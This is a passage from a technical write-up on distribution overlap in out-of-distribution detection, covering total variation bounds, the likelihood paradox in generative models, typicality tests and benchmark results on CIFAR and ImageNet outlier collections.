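The overlap lemma applies however little P and Q overlap, but for a single pair the guaranteed excess risk shrinks with the mass they share. For images and texts, which have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, it is hard to rule out overlap entirely, even when the amount is negligible.

### Overlap with almost no shared mass

Suppose a camera adds normally distributed noise to every pixel. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) shows that adding noise that has a density to any distribution produces a distribution with a density. Normal noise has positive density everywhere, so the distribution of noisy images does too. Noisy digits therefore overlap with noisy letters and with noisy photographs of pandas.

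Two language models with the same vocabulary also overlap if they sample from all the tokens (words or parts of words). At each step the softmax assigns every token a positive probability, so both models give every finite string a positive probability. But that probability can be tiny. A string of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. If a model samples only from its few most likely tokens at each step, most strings become impossible.

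No finite sample can show that the overlap is exactly zero. Suppose a test examines n inputs from P and n from Q and reports no overlap. Let Q′ be a mixture that draws from P with probability η and from Q otherwise. All n draws from Q′ come from Q with probability (1 − η)ⁿ. If η is far below 1/n, this probability is close to 1, so the test almost always gives the same result for Q′, even though P and Q′ share at least η of their mass.

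However, a sample can put an upper bound on the overlap. If a fixed detector makes no errors on 10,000 fresh inputs from each distribution, then with 95% confidence both of its error rates are at most 0.037%. The overlap cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, so with the same confidence it is at most 0.074%.

For continuous data, a sample cannot prove any overlap either. If we replace P with the uniform distribution on a huge finite list of points drawn from P, and do the same for Q, the two lists share no points. The TV between the new distributions is therefore 1, but a sample of ordinary size looks just as it did before. With digital images, finding the same image in both samples would prove overlap.

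### Many small differences

Let P consist of d independent standard normal coordinates, and let Q be the same except that every coordinate has mean 0.1. The best detector adds up the coordinates and rejects inputs with a large total. The two means are 0.1 · √d apart, and

TV(P, Q) = 2Φ(0.05 · √d) − 1

| Dimension d | Distance between the means | TV | Shared mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.960 |
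| 100 | 1 | 0.383 | 0.617 |
| 784 (grey image, 28 by 28) | 2.8 | 0.838 | 0.162 |
| 3,072 (colour image, 32 by 32) | 5.5 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.9999994 | 0.0000006 |

In one dimension the distributions are almost impossible to tell apart, but in 10,000 dimensions their total variation distance (TV) is within one millionth of 1. Evidence accumulates across independent coordinates as it does across a batch of inputs from one source, so an input with d such coordinates carries as much evidence as d separate numbers.

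This depends on the differences being spread over many coordinates. If only 100 coordinates differ, TV stays at 0.383 however many others there are. It also depends on the coordinates being nearly independent. Suppose every pair of coordinates has a correlation of just 0.01 because they all share a random component with a standard deviation of 0.1, like a slight change in the brightness of a whole image. Averaging over more coordinates reduces the rest of the noise but not this component, whose standard deviation equals the difference in means. TV therefore doesn't exceed 0.383 in any dimension.

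High dimension also helps an oracle more than it helps a learner. Suppose each coordinate of Q has mean 0.1 or −0.1, and the learner does not know which signs are correct. In 10,000 dimensions, each possible Q's distance from P is within one millionth of the maximum. But without the signs, the learner can use little except the sizes of the coordinates. The squared length of an input averages 10,000 under P and 10,100 under Q, with a standard deviation of about 141. A threshold halfway between these averages gives a detection rate only about 0.28 above the false-alarm rate. By the Kraft–Le Cam theorem, no detector can guarantee a noticeably larger gap, because the even mixture of all these outlier distributions is about 0.28 from P.

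### Density ratios with a fixed bound

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, studied overlap in research that compares treated and untreated people. Such comparisons require people with similar characteristics in both groups. Many statistical methods assume strict overlap, meaning that each person's probability of treatment, given their characteristics, is between η and 1 − η. In detection, this would mean that even an oracle has at least an η chance of being wrong about any given input.

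Strict overlap becomes very demanding in high dimensions. If the two groups are equally large, D'Amour and colleagues' result implies that

average difference in means ≤ √( (1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) · s / d )

where the average runs over the d coordinates and s is the largest variance in any direction, under whichever distribution makes it smaller. For uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, s is 1. With η = 0.1, the bound is 0.267 in 100 dimensions and 0.027 in 10,000. An average difference of 0.1 is incompatible with strict overlap once there are more than 711 coordinates. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the resulting tension: measuring more characteristics makes a comparison of the groups more credible in one respect, but makes overlap less plausible.

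D'Amour and colleagues also bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio. With η = 0.1 and equal groups, it cannot exceed 1.76. The divergence is a sum with one term for each coordinate, and each term measures how much evidence that coordinate adds to the earlier ones. No term is negative and the total is bounded, so the average coordinate must add very little when there are many of them.

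These results do not show that overlap in the weaker, density sense disappears. Two different normal distributions never satisfy strict overlap, even in one dimension, because at least one of the two ratios of their densities is unbounded. For example, the two distributions in the first row of the table share 96% of their mass but do not satisfy strict overlap.

Another of their inequalities does limit the amount of overlap. The proportion of inputs whose probability of being an outlier is between 10% and 90% is at most ten times the Bayes error. In the example with 3,072 dimensions and equal numbers of ordinary inputs and outliers, the Bayes error is 0.0028, so at most 2.8% of inputs are that ambiguous.

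High dimension does not always force the means to be nearly equal. If a few hidden factors drive all the coordinates, s grows in proportion to d and the bound does not shrink. Strict overlap can also hold in any dimension if the two groups differ only through a simple summary of their characteristics. In the toy version of digits and letters, the three shapes can preserve overlap in the density sense in the same way. If digits and letters of the same shape have the same distribution of pixels, a higher resolution gives no further information about whether a stroke is a 1 or an l, and TV stays at 0.8.

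### Thin surfaces in a large space

Arjovsky and Bottou's argument is geometric and does not rely on adding up small differences. They studied generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Researchers often assume that real images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A handwritten 7 can vary in slant or thickness, but most arbitrary changes to its pixels do not produce another plausible digit. The images from a typical generator that takes 100 random numbers as input also lie on surfaces of at most 100 dimensions.

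Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a perfect discriminator exists, and hence that TV is 1, under three assumptions:

- Each distribution lies on a closed manifold with fewer dimensions than the whole space.
- Each distribution gives probability zero to any part of its manifold that has zero area (or length, or volume).
- The manifolds do not "perfectly align", which means that they cross cleanly wherever they meet.

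Two crossing line segments in the plane illustrate the theorem. They share one point, but a uniform distribution on either segment gives that point probability zero. A detector that checks which segment an input lies on is therefore right with probability 1.

To justify the third assumption, Arjovsky and Bottou show that if each manifold is shifted by an independent random amount, however small, then with probability 1 the manifolds fail to align. Two 50-dimensional surfaces in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images would then almost surely not meet at all. They also trained a generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, fixed it, and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's error quickly fell to zero, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked very good.

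The random-shift argument is less convincing for digits and letters. The positions of the manifolds of 1s and ls are related, because people write both characters with the same pen stroke. The two surfaces may coincide over a whole region, which would violate the third assumption. The second assumption is also an idealization for digital images, since rounding to 256 grey levels gives individual images positive probability.

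Even a little noise makes the theorem inapplicable, although TV may hardly change. Take two parallel segments of equal length, side by side at a distance s, and add normal noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. In any number of dimensions,

TV = 2Φ( s/(2σ) ) − 1

Without noise, TV is exactly 1. With noise, TV is within one millionth of 1 if the gap is ten times σ, but only 0.383 if the gap equals σ. Arjovsky and Bottou also point out that noise makes distributions on nearby manifolds almost overlap. How much they overlap depends on the ratio of the gap to the noise, and the number of pixels does not determine that ratio.

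### Outliers drawn from P

Overlap can also persist because some of the outliers come from P itself. Suppose a tenth of the images in a collection of letters are misfiled digits. Then Q = 0.1 · P + 0.9 · R, where R is the distribution of the actual letters. For any event A,

P(A) − Q(A) = 0.9 · (P(A) − R(A))

TV(P, Q) is therefore 0.9 · TV(P, R), which is at most 0.9 whatever the dimension. Any detector's two error rates sum to at least 0.1, and no detector's AUC can exceed 0.95. If the outlier share α is unknown and the hypothesis space contains the two constant rules, the worst-case excess risk is at least 0.05.

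This overlap depends on what counts as an outlier. If the misfiled digits count as ordinary inputs, the test inputs have the same distribution as before, but the outlier distribution becomes R and its share becomes 0.9α. The problem then disappears if P and R do not overlap. Relabelling some of the letters as draws from P cannot remove the overlap caused by the ambiguous strokes, because letters never contain double loops and so Q cannot be a mixture that includes P.

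### Outliers with high likelihood

The amount of overlap is also central to a dispute about generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. Many also assign each input a likelihood, which is its probability or density under the model. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that likelihood alone cannot identify the training data. Glow, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN's images of house numbers than to its own training images, although a person would rarely confuse the two collections.

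More recent models have the same problem. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a newer type of flow on CIFAR-10 and ranked images by likelihood. The AUC against house numbers was 0.105, far worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. When they trained on house numbers and used CIFAR-10 as outliers, the AUC was 0.980.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation based on high-dimensional geometry. A standard normal distribution in d dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all its samples lie about √d away from it. In 3,072 dimensions, more than 99% of samples are between 53 and 58 units from the centre. The density at the centre is about e¹⁵³⁶ times that at a typical sample, but so little volume lies near the centre that samples practically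 never fall there.

They saw a parallel in image models. Of all the inputs tested on a model of clothing images, an all-black image had the highest density, but nobody had observed the model producing such an image. The CIFAR-10 model likewise never produced anything resembling a house number. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that a detector should check whether an input belongs to the model's typical set, where the log-likelihood is close to its average. They flag x if

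| −log p(x) − H | > ε

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. They can also apply the test to a batch by averaging over its inputs. They acknowledge that it may fail if the outliers' typical set lies inside the model's.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also started from the observation that the typical set and the region of high density may not coincide. But they cautioned that the idea is hard to extend beyond simple cases such as distributions with independent coordinates, and wrote that nobody had yet successfully applied it to single inputs from general distributions.

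### Does the explanation require too much overlap?

Zhang and colleagues proved that every score of a broad kind does no better than chance on some outlier distributions. They also rejected the typical-set explanation, which they interpreted as a claim about the data's true distribution, although Nalisnick and colleagues had written about the model's typical set. If house numbers lie in a high-density region of the true CIFAR-10 distribution, the two distributions overlap in support. No detector could then be perfect, and a wrong model of the CIFAR-10 distribution could outperform the right one.

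But this kind of overlap need not be large. Let P be the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and let Q be the same distribution shrunk towards the centre by 10%. Both have positive density everywhere, so they overlap. Nearly every outlier has a higher density under P than nearly every ordinary input, so ranking by density is almost always wrong. However, ordinary inputs lie about 55.4 from the centre and outliers about 49.9, so a threshold between these distances has error rates of only about 0.002% each. The typical-set explanation requires some overlap, but not enough to make detection noticeably harder.

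Zhang and colleagues' argument from the images themselves is more persuasive. They write that one would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples, though they acknowledge that this assumption cannot be tested.

They also object that the typical set is arbitrary. Suppose each coordinate of a sequence is independently 1 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise. Typical sequences have about 75% ones, so the all-ones sequence is not typical, although it is the most probable. Replacing a typical sequence in the set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. With 100 coordinates, the all-ones sequence is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones.

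The argument shows that size and probability alone cannot justify the typical set. But rejecting either sequence hardly changes the false-alarm rate, so the choice of which to reject depends on which is more likely under the outlier distribution Q. This requires an assumption about Q that cannot be derived from the geometry of P.

### Estimation error

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the models are wrong about inputs that P never produces. In their example, P is uniform on a million points and Q is uniform on 10,000 others. A model moves 1% of the probability from P's points to Q's and spreads it evenly. Each ordinary point now has probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and each outlier has 10⁻⁶, so the model ranks every outlier above every ordinary input. Yet 99% of its samples are still points that P can produce, and its average log-likelihood on ordinary data falls by only about 0.01, from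 −13.82 to −13.83. If Q has only 100 points, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough.

A model can therefore generate good images and fit new ordinary data well but still fail as a detector. Zhang and colleagues think this may apply to images of house numbers, because smooth images have far fewer possible pixel patterns than textured ones. On this view, when the typicality test works, it does so by compensating for a known error in the model. If the model gives outliers too much likelihood, the test can flag them by their unusually high values.

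They also trained a model to give low likelihood to particular outliers, and its likelihood on ordinary images could remain high. This suggests that models of the same type can fit the training data about equally well without the failure, which supports estimation error as the explanation. The result does not prove that the true density of house numbers is zero.

### Later arguments on both sides

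Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that estimation error cannot be the whole problem, because density depends on the choice of coordinates. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information about an input but multiplies its density by a factor that can vary from point to point. For a distribution whose density is positive on a convex region, one can choose coordinates in which every input has the same density, so the typicality test accepts them all. A normal distribution has its highest density at the centre in the usual coordinates, but if one describes each point by its distance from the centre and its direction, the density peaks at a distance near √d and falls to zero at the centre.

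Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of coordinates cannot move an input from outside the support of P to inside it. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere, so the disagreement again depends on whether the supports overlap. Le Lan and Dinh's argument also does not apply to models that assign probabilities to digital images, because relabelling the images does not change those probabilities, yet such models have shown the same failures. A change of coordinates also leaves the ratio of q to p and the total variation distance unchanged, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor.

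*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why the problem arises when the outliers are simpler than the training data. A model can have a very high density around a thin, low-dimensional set but give it almost no probability, because the set has almost no volume. Suppose a model in three dimensions puts 99.9% of its probability near a flat sheet of width about 1 and 0.1% near a line of length about 1, both with a thickness of 0.0005. The density at the centre of the line is then about twice that at the centre of the sheet, although only one sample in a thousand falls near the line. The paper's detector therefore accepts an input only if it has a high likelihood and the model's density extends in enough directions around it.

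Like Zhang and colleagues, they place the outliers where the true density is close to zero. They assume that the manifolds of ordinary data and outliers do not overlap, because they consider detection ill-posed otherwise. That claim is too strong, because detection with overlap still has a well-defined best solution, although that solution makes some errors.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an identity from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022). For a model M, the average log-likelihood on P minus the average on Q equals

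KL(Q, M) − KL(P, M) + H(Q) − H(P)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H is the entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is. The difference can be negative even when the model fits P well, if Q is much less varied than P. In Zhang and colleagues' example with 10,000 outliers, the terms are 4.61 − 0.01 + 9.21 − 13.82 = −0.01. However, if the model were exact and the supports disjoint, KL(Q, M) would be infinite and the failure could not occur. The identity is therefore compatible with both explanations. In an experiment, Kim and Yoon added random noise to the house numbers, which makes them more varied, and the AUC of Glow's likelihood rose from very low values to nearly 1.

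Researchers still use typicality. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) acknowledges the criticism but cites strong benchmark results for a version based on how fast the log-likelihood changes with the input. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that most proposed corrections, including typicality, still reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers.

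Bomatter and colleagues' results show how much such a reduction can lose. Their model converts each image into 3,072 numbers that should look like independent standard normal draws if the image is ordinary. They treat the numbers from a single image as a batch of samples, testing whether they have the right distribution and whether they are correlated. Their AUC was 0.946 for detecting images of house numbers, compared with 0.790 for the typicality test, and 0.671 for detecting photographs of celebrities, compared with 0.421.

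They also found that the images the typicality test rated most suspicious were ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds, which had very high likelihoods. In a standard normal distribution with as many dimensions as these images, log-likelihoods stay within a narrow band around their average. The model's log-likelihoods for CIFAR-10 vary so widely that, in the comparison with house numbers, CIFAR-10 images had both the highest and the lowest values. At least for this model, the normal distribution is a poor guide to the likelihoods of real images.

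## How much overlap do real benchmarks show?

Geometry alone does not tell us how much mass two collections of images share, but the test results of any detector set an upper limit. Since its two error rates add up to at least the shared mass, 1 − TV(P, Q), TV is at least 1 − 2e if they average e. Rearranging the limit that TV places on the AUC gives

shared mass ≤ √( 2 · (1 − AUC) )

An AUC of 0.9 therefore allows a shared mass of up to 0.447, an AUC of 0.98 allows up to 0.2, and an AUC of 0.999 allows up to 0.045. The actual overlap can be smaller than these limits. For example, the normal distributions N(0, 1) and N(2, 1) share 0.317 of their mass, but the best possible AUC for telling them apart is 0.921, which gives a limit of 0.397.

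A low AUC does not prove any overlap, because the detector may be poor. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) compares several scores computed from one classifier, with ImageNet photographs as ordinary data and the NINCO collection as outliers. The energy score has an AUC of 0.641, which allows a shared mass of up to 0.85. The best score has an AUC of 0.886 on the same images, which lowers the limit to 0.48.

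A detector used to set this limit may use any knowledge of the outliers, because total variation (TV) describes what a detector that knew both distributions could do. Even a classifier trained on labelled outliers gives a valid limit, provided it is tested on new images.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses pretrained DINOv3 image networks without changing them. The method computes the mean and covariance of a network's features (its internal description of an image) over unlabelled CIFAR-10 photographs. It then ranks new images by their Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which measures distance in each direction relative to how much the ordinary data vary in that direction. The table compares this method with two earlier ones listed in the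 paper, using CIFAR-100 images as outliers.

| Detector | AUC | Shared mass at most |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality test (2019) | 0.548 | 0.951 |
| Energy-based generative model (2021) | 0.830 | 0.583 |
| DINOv3, small | 0.864 | 0.522 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.923 | 0.392 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.970 | 0.245 |

The actual overlap is the same in every row, and the rows differ only in how tightly they bound it. TV is symmetric, so the limit of 0.245 also applies when CIFAR-100 is the ordinary data. Barkley and colleagues tested a second detector in that direction, and its AUC of 0.943 would on its own allow a shared mass of up to 0.338.

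Their detector used neither class labels nor outliers, but its network had learned from an enormous collection of unlabelled images, which probably included many pictures of the kinds of things in CIFAR-100. That training helped more than outliers had helped an older method. The error rates of Du and colleagues' detector, which trained on a mixture containing CIFAR-100 images, show only that the shared mass is at most 0.295.

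### ImageNet and its near outliers

SSB-hard and NINCO are two common collections of near outliers for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from other classes that are close to ImageNet's in a dictionary-based hierarchy, and NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested eight image classifiers with 21 detection scores each. The table shows three of the classifiers, with the best score for each collection. Each limit is based on either the AUC or the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, whichever gives the stricter limit.

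| Network | Training before ImageNet | SSB-hard AUC | Shared mass at most | NINCO AUC | Shared mass at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | None | 0.783 | 0.659 | 0.865 | 0.520 |
| DINOv3-7B | Unlabelled images | 0.855 | 0.539 | 0.960 | 0.231 |
| EVA02-L | Unlabelled images, then ImageNet-21k | 0.927 | 0.381 | 0.967 | 0.219 |

None of the scores was fitted to outliers, but choosing the best of 21 scores on the test images makes the results slightly optimistic. Broad pretraining clearly matters. SSB-hard's images come from ImageNet-21k, ImageNet's much larger parent collection, so EVA02-L had probably trained on labelled examples of the outlier classes.

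The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to pretrain on data that includes the outlier classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares 54 models and finds that AUC jumps for those pretrained on ImageNet-21k when the outliers also come from ImageNet-21k. But Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), who created NINCO, find in *In or Out?* no substantial difference in the benefit between outlier classes that occur in ImageNet-21k and those that don't.

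### Outliers that show training classes

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein also checked whether the images in popular test sets for ImageNet were outliers. By the usual definition, an outlier must not show an object from any training class, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each test set and found many that did not meet this definition. Sometimes the problem affected a whole class, such as "hayfield" in a test set of places, because "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases, the object was incidental, such as a plate next to a table knife or a zebra among striped textures.

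Test images that are labeled as outliers but show a training class penalize good detectors. In one example, a strong network recognized a pole beside a desert road and accepted the image, which counted as a miss. A weaker network recognized nothing and rejected the image, which was scored as correct. In a collection of species photographs, more than 85% of a strong detector's apparent misses showed a training class.

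The table combines the shares that Bitterwolf and colleagues found with Rozumnyi and colleagues' results for EVA02-L on the full collections and the cleaned samples. Miss rates are at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Collection | Share showing a training class | AUC, full | AUC, cleaned | Miss rate, full | Miss rate, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.946 | 0.983 | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.884 | 0.974 | 40.2% | 15.1% |
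| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 0.921 | 0.986 | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.927 | 0.944 | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.941 | 0.983 | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.988 | 0.990 | 5.8% | 4.3% |

Across the eleven collections that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared, cleaning reduced the average miss rate from 22.6% to 12.2%. For SSB-hard, cleaning lowers the limit on the shared mass from 0.381 to 0.29, though the cleaned sample contains only 208 images.

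The table's figures show that the contaminated share does not measure overlap. If a fraction c of the outliers were random draws from P, like the misfiled digits among the letters, no detector's AUC could exceed 1 − c/2. For Places, this ceiling would be 0.703, but the measured AUC on the full collection is 0.946. The contaminated images must therefore differ from typical ImageNet photographs, perhaps because the training object is small or in the background. A detector that rejects such an image correctly identifies it as out-of-distribution, even though it contains an object from a training class.

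### Outliers inside ImageNet

In-distribution datasets also contain outliers. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found that 3.8% show no object from any ImageNet class. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined 2,597 images that the relabelling had left without a class. Their annotators had a language model's description of each image, reverse image search and examples of similar classes. They identified 655 images as true outliers and named what each one shows, such as a Denison barb (a fish) that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 did show a training class, and 980 remained unresolved.

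The 655 outliers make up 1.3% of the validation set. If P is the distribution that ImageNet's collectors sampled and Q is the distribution of such mislabelled images, then P is a mixture in which Q has a weight of about 1.3%, so the two share at least 0.013 of their mass. Detection scores can never provide such a lower limit on overlap, but this one is small. It also disappears if P is redefined to exclude the mislabelled images, as Rozumnyi and colleagues did for their tests.

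Even then, the 655 images are very hard to detect. EVA02-L's best AUC on them is 0.842, and it misses 65.0% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 16.9% for NINCO. One reason is that these images come from the same source as the ordinary ones, so a detector cannot use differences in how people collected them. Another is that the set includes only images that ImageNet's original human checkers had accepted as belonging to a training class.

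Human disagreement about labels doesn't directly estimate the Bayes error, because much of it is about which class is right, not whether the image is an outlier. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that a third of the images have more than one correct label. Such images can confuse a detector even when they are clearly not outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that scores based on a classifier's uncertainty have an AUC of only about 0.6 when the ordinary images have several correct labels.

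The 980 unresolved images, 2.0% of the validation set, are more relevant. If these were the only images that both P and Q could produce, the shared mass would be at most 0.02, and the Bayes error at even odds would be at most 1%. This is only a rough guide, because some of the 980 are corrupted or show no object, and people may miss evidence that is present in the pixels.

### Recognizing the collection

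*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) shows how an upper limit on overlap differs from a forecast of detector performance. Lee and Kang trained linear classifiers on network features to separate ordinary images from outliers. In one test, the classifier trained on half of an outlier collection and was scored on the other half. In the other test, it trained only on different outlier collections. The last column gives results for a score that uses no outliers.

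| Ordinary data | Same collection in training | Other collections in training | No outliers in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

The figures are AUCs averaged over networks and outlier collections. For CIFAR-100, training on the wrong outliers was worse than training on none.

The first column is the relevant one for overlap. Its average AUC of 0.989 for ImageNet implies that the five outlier collections share, on average, at most 0.148 of their mass with ImageNet. Since no AUC can exceed 1, this average also means that each collection's AUC is at least 0.945, so SSB-hard shares at most 0.33 of its mass with ImageNet. This limit is stricter than the one EVA02-L gives for the full collection.

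But about four in ten SSB-hard images show a training class. A detector that recognized only unfamiliar objects would accept these, and its AUC would be much lower. The linear classifier must be using other features of the collection. Lee and Kang trace much of the effect to which training classes the outliers resemble. They gave a classifier each image's distances from the average features of every class, either in a fixed order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the distances but hides which class each one belongs to. On ImageNet, switching from the same collection to other collections lowered AUC (on a scale of 100) by 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 points with sorting. On CIFAR-100, the drops were 16.8 and 6.8 points.

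For linear classifiers, they also derive a formula for the loss. Let L be the distance between the average features of the ordinary images and those of the test outliers, in units that account for the spread of the data. Let θ be the angle between this displacement and the corresponding one for the outliers used in training. Training on the right outliers separates the average scores by L standard deviations, while training on the others separates them by only L · cos θ, so the loss is

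L · (1 − cos θ)

If L is 4 and the angle is 60 degrees, the separation falls from 4 to 2. For normally distributed scores, this lowers the AUC from 0.998 to 0.921. Across 274 combinations of networks and features, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.973.

### Overlap in feature space

Most detectors look at a network's features instead of the pixels, and this can make separable inputs look alike. Any rule based on features is also a rule based on inputs, so for a feature map φ,

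TV(φ(P), φ(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

Suppose a feature in the toy version of digits and letters records only whether a character has a double loop. Strokes and forks then become indistinguishable. The shared mass rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the total variation distance falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example with real images. A network was trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, reaching 95% accuracy, and was then tested with dogs as outliers. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and in a plot of the two main directions of variation, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

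The total variation (TV) distance between cats and dogs may not have fallen. If the network gives every image a slightly different list of features, no information is lost, and some extremely complicated rule could still separate the two. In practice, the features are so intermingled that no one could learn such a rule from a reasonably sized sample.

The paper estimates this effect with a linear "oracle" trained on outliers. For the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2, the oracle's AUC was below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, another collection from ImageNet-21k. The paper calls the remaining gap irreducible for every feature-based method. That is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might do better, although Lee and Kang gained almost nothing by replacing their linear classifier with a small neural network (from 0.989 to 0.991 on ImageNet, and from 0.945 to 0.942 on CIFAR-100). The gap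 is certainly not a property of the images, because EVA02-L, which has different features, reaches an AUC of 0.962 on ImageNet-OOD without any detector trained on outliers.

A detector can also fail to find the information it needs even when the features contain it. The same paper used outliers to choose how many of the main directions of variation to include in the Mahalanobis distance, which raised the AUC by more than ten points on average. But the directions that were best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and plants, so an engineer without outliers can't know which directions to keep.

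In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) studied how the best detection score depends on the features. They trained convolutional networks and transformers on four image collections and grouped the outliers into near, middle and far. For convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between the top classes did best on near outliers, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on farther ones. For transformers, the leading scores measured how poorly an image's features fit the main directions of the ordinary data.

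Eight measurements of the training features, such as how tightly each class clusters around its average, partly predicted which scores would work. After learning this relationship on one type of convolutional network, the method recommended a shortlist of scores for another type. The best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best available than the strongest single score did. This comparison favours the shortlist, because an engineer must still choose one score from it without seeing outliers.

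The choice of score may matter less for larger networks. Barkley and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance with a score based on the local shape of the feature distribution, using 200 ImageNet classes as ordinary data and SSB-hard and NINCO as outliers. The two scores' average AUCs differed by 0.093 for the small DINOv3 network, 0.037 for the base version and 0.005 for the large one.

### Do near outliers overlap with ordinary data?

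Fang and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 overlap. The benchmark results do not settle this, because an AUC below 1, however low, can neither rule out overlap nor prove it. The results do show that the two datasets share at most about a quarter of their probability mass. If the overlap were that large, a detector that does not know the outlier share α would have a worst-case excess risk of at least 0.12.

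The results do undermine the inference that classes overlap because they look similar or because a detector fails to separate them. A strong detector in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with ImageNet's sea lions. Yet a classifier trained on ImageNet-21k, which has a class for fur seals, labeled 92% of them correctly and only 6% as sea lions. These figures don't bound the total variation distance, because they leave out how often the classifier mistakes sea lions for fur seals. The detector also missed 84% of doughnuts, which people seldom confuse with ImageNet's bagels.

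Rozumnyi and colleagues' most informative experiment used networks that match images with text. Their detector compares an image with the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and with a list of names for other things, and flags the image as an outlier if the other names match too well. They used a language model to build this list, generating 20 similar things that are not in ImageNet for each class. With this list, the detector missed 58.6% of the 655 hidden outliers at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over eight networks. When the list contained the outliers' true names instead, it missed 13.8% on average, and the best network missed 6.0%.

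The true names came from the same 655 images, so these miss rates are too optimistic for new outliers and do not give a valid limit on the shared mass. But only the list of names changed, not the networks or the images, so most of the misses with the language model's list came from not knowing what the outliers would be, rather than from overlap with the ordinary images.
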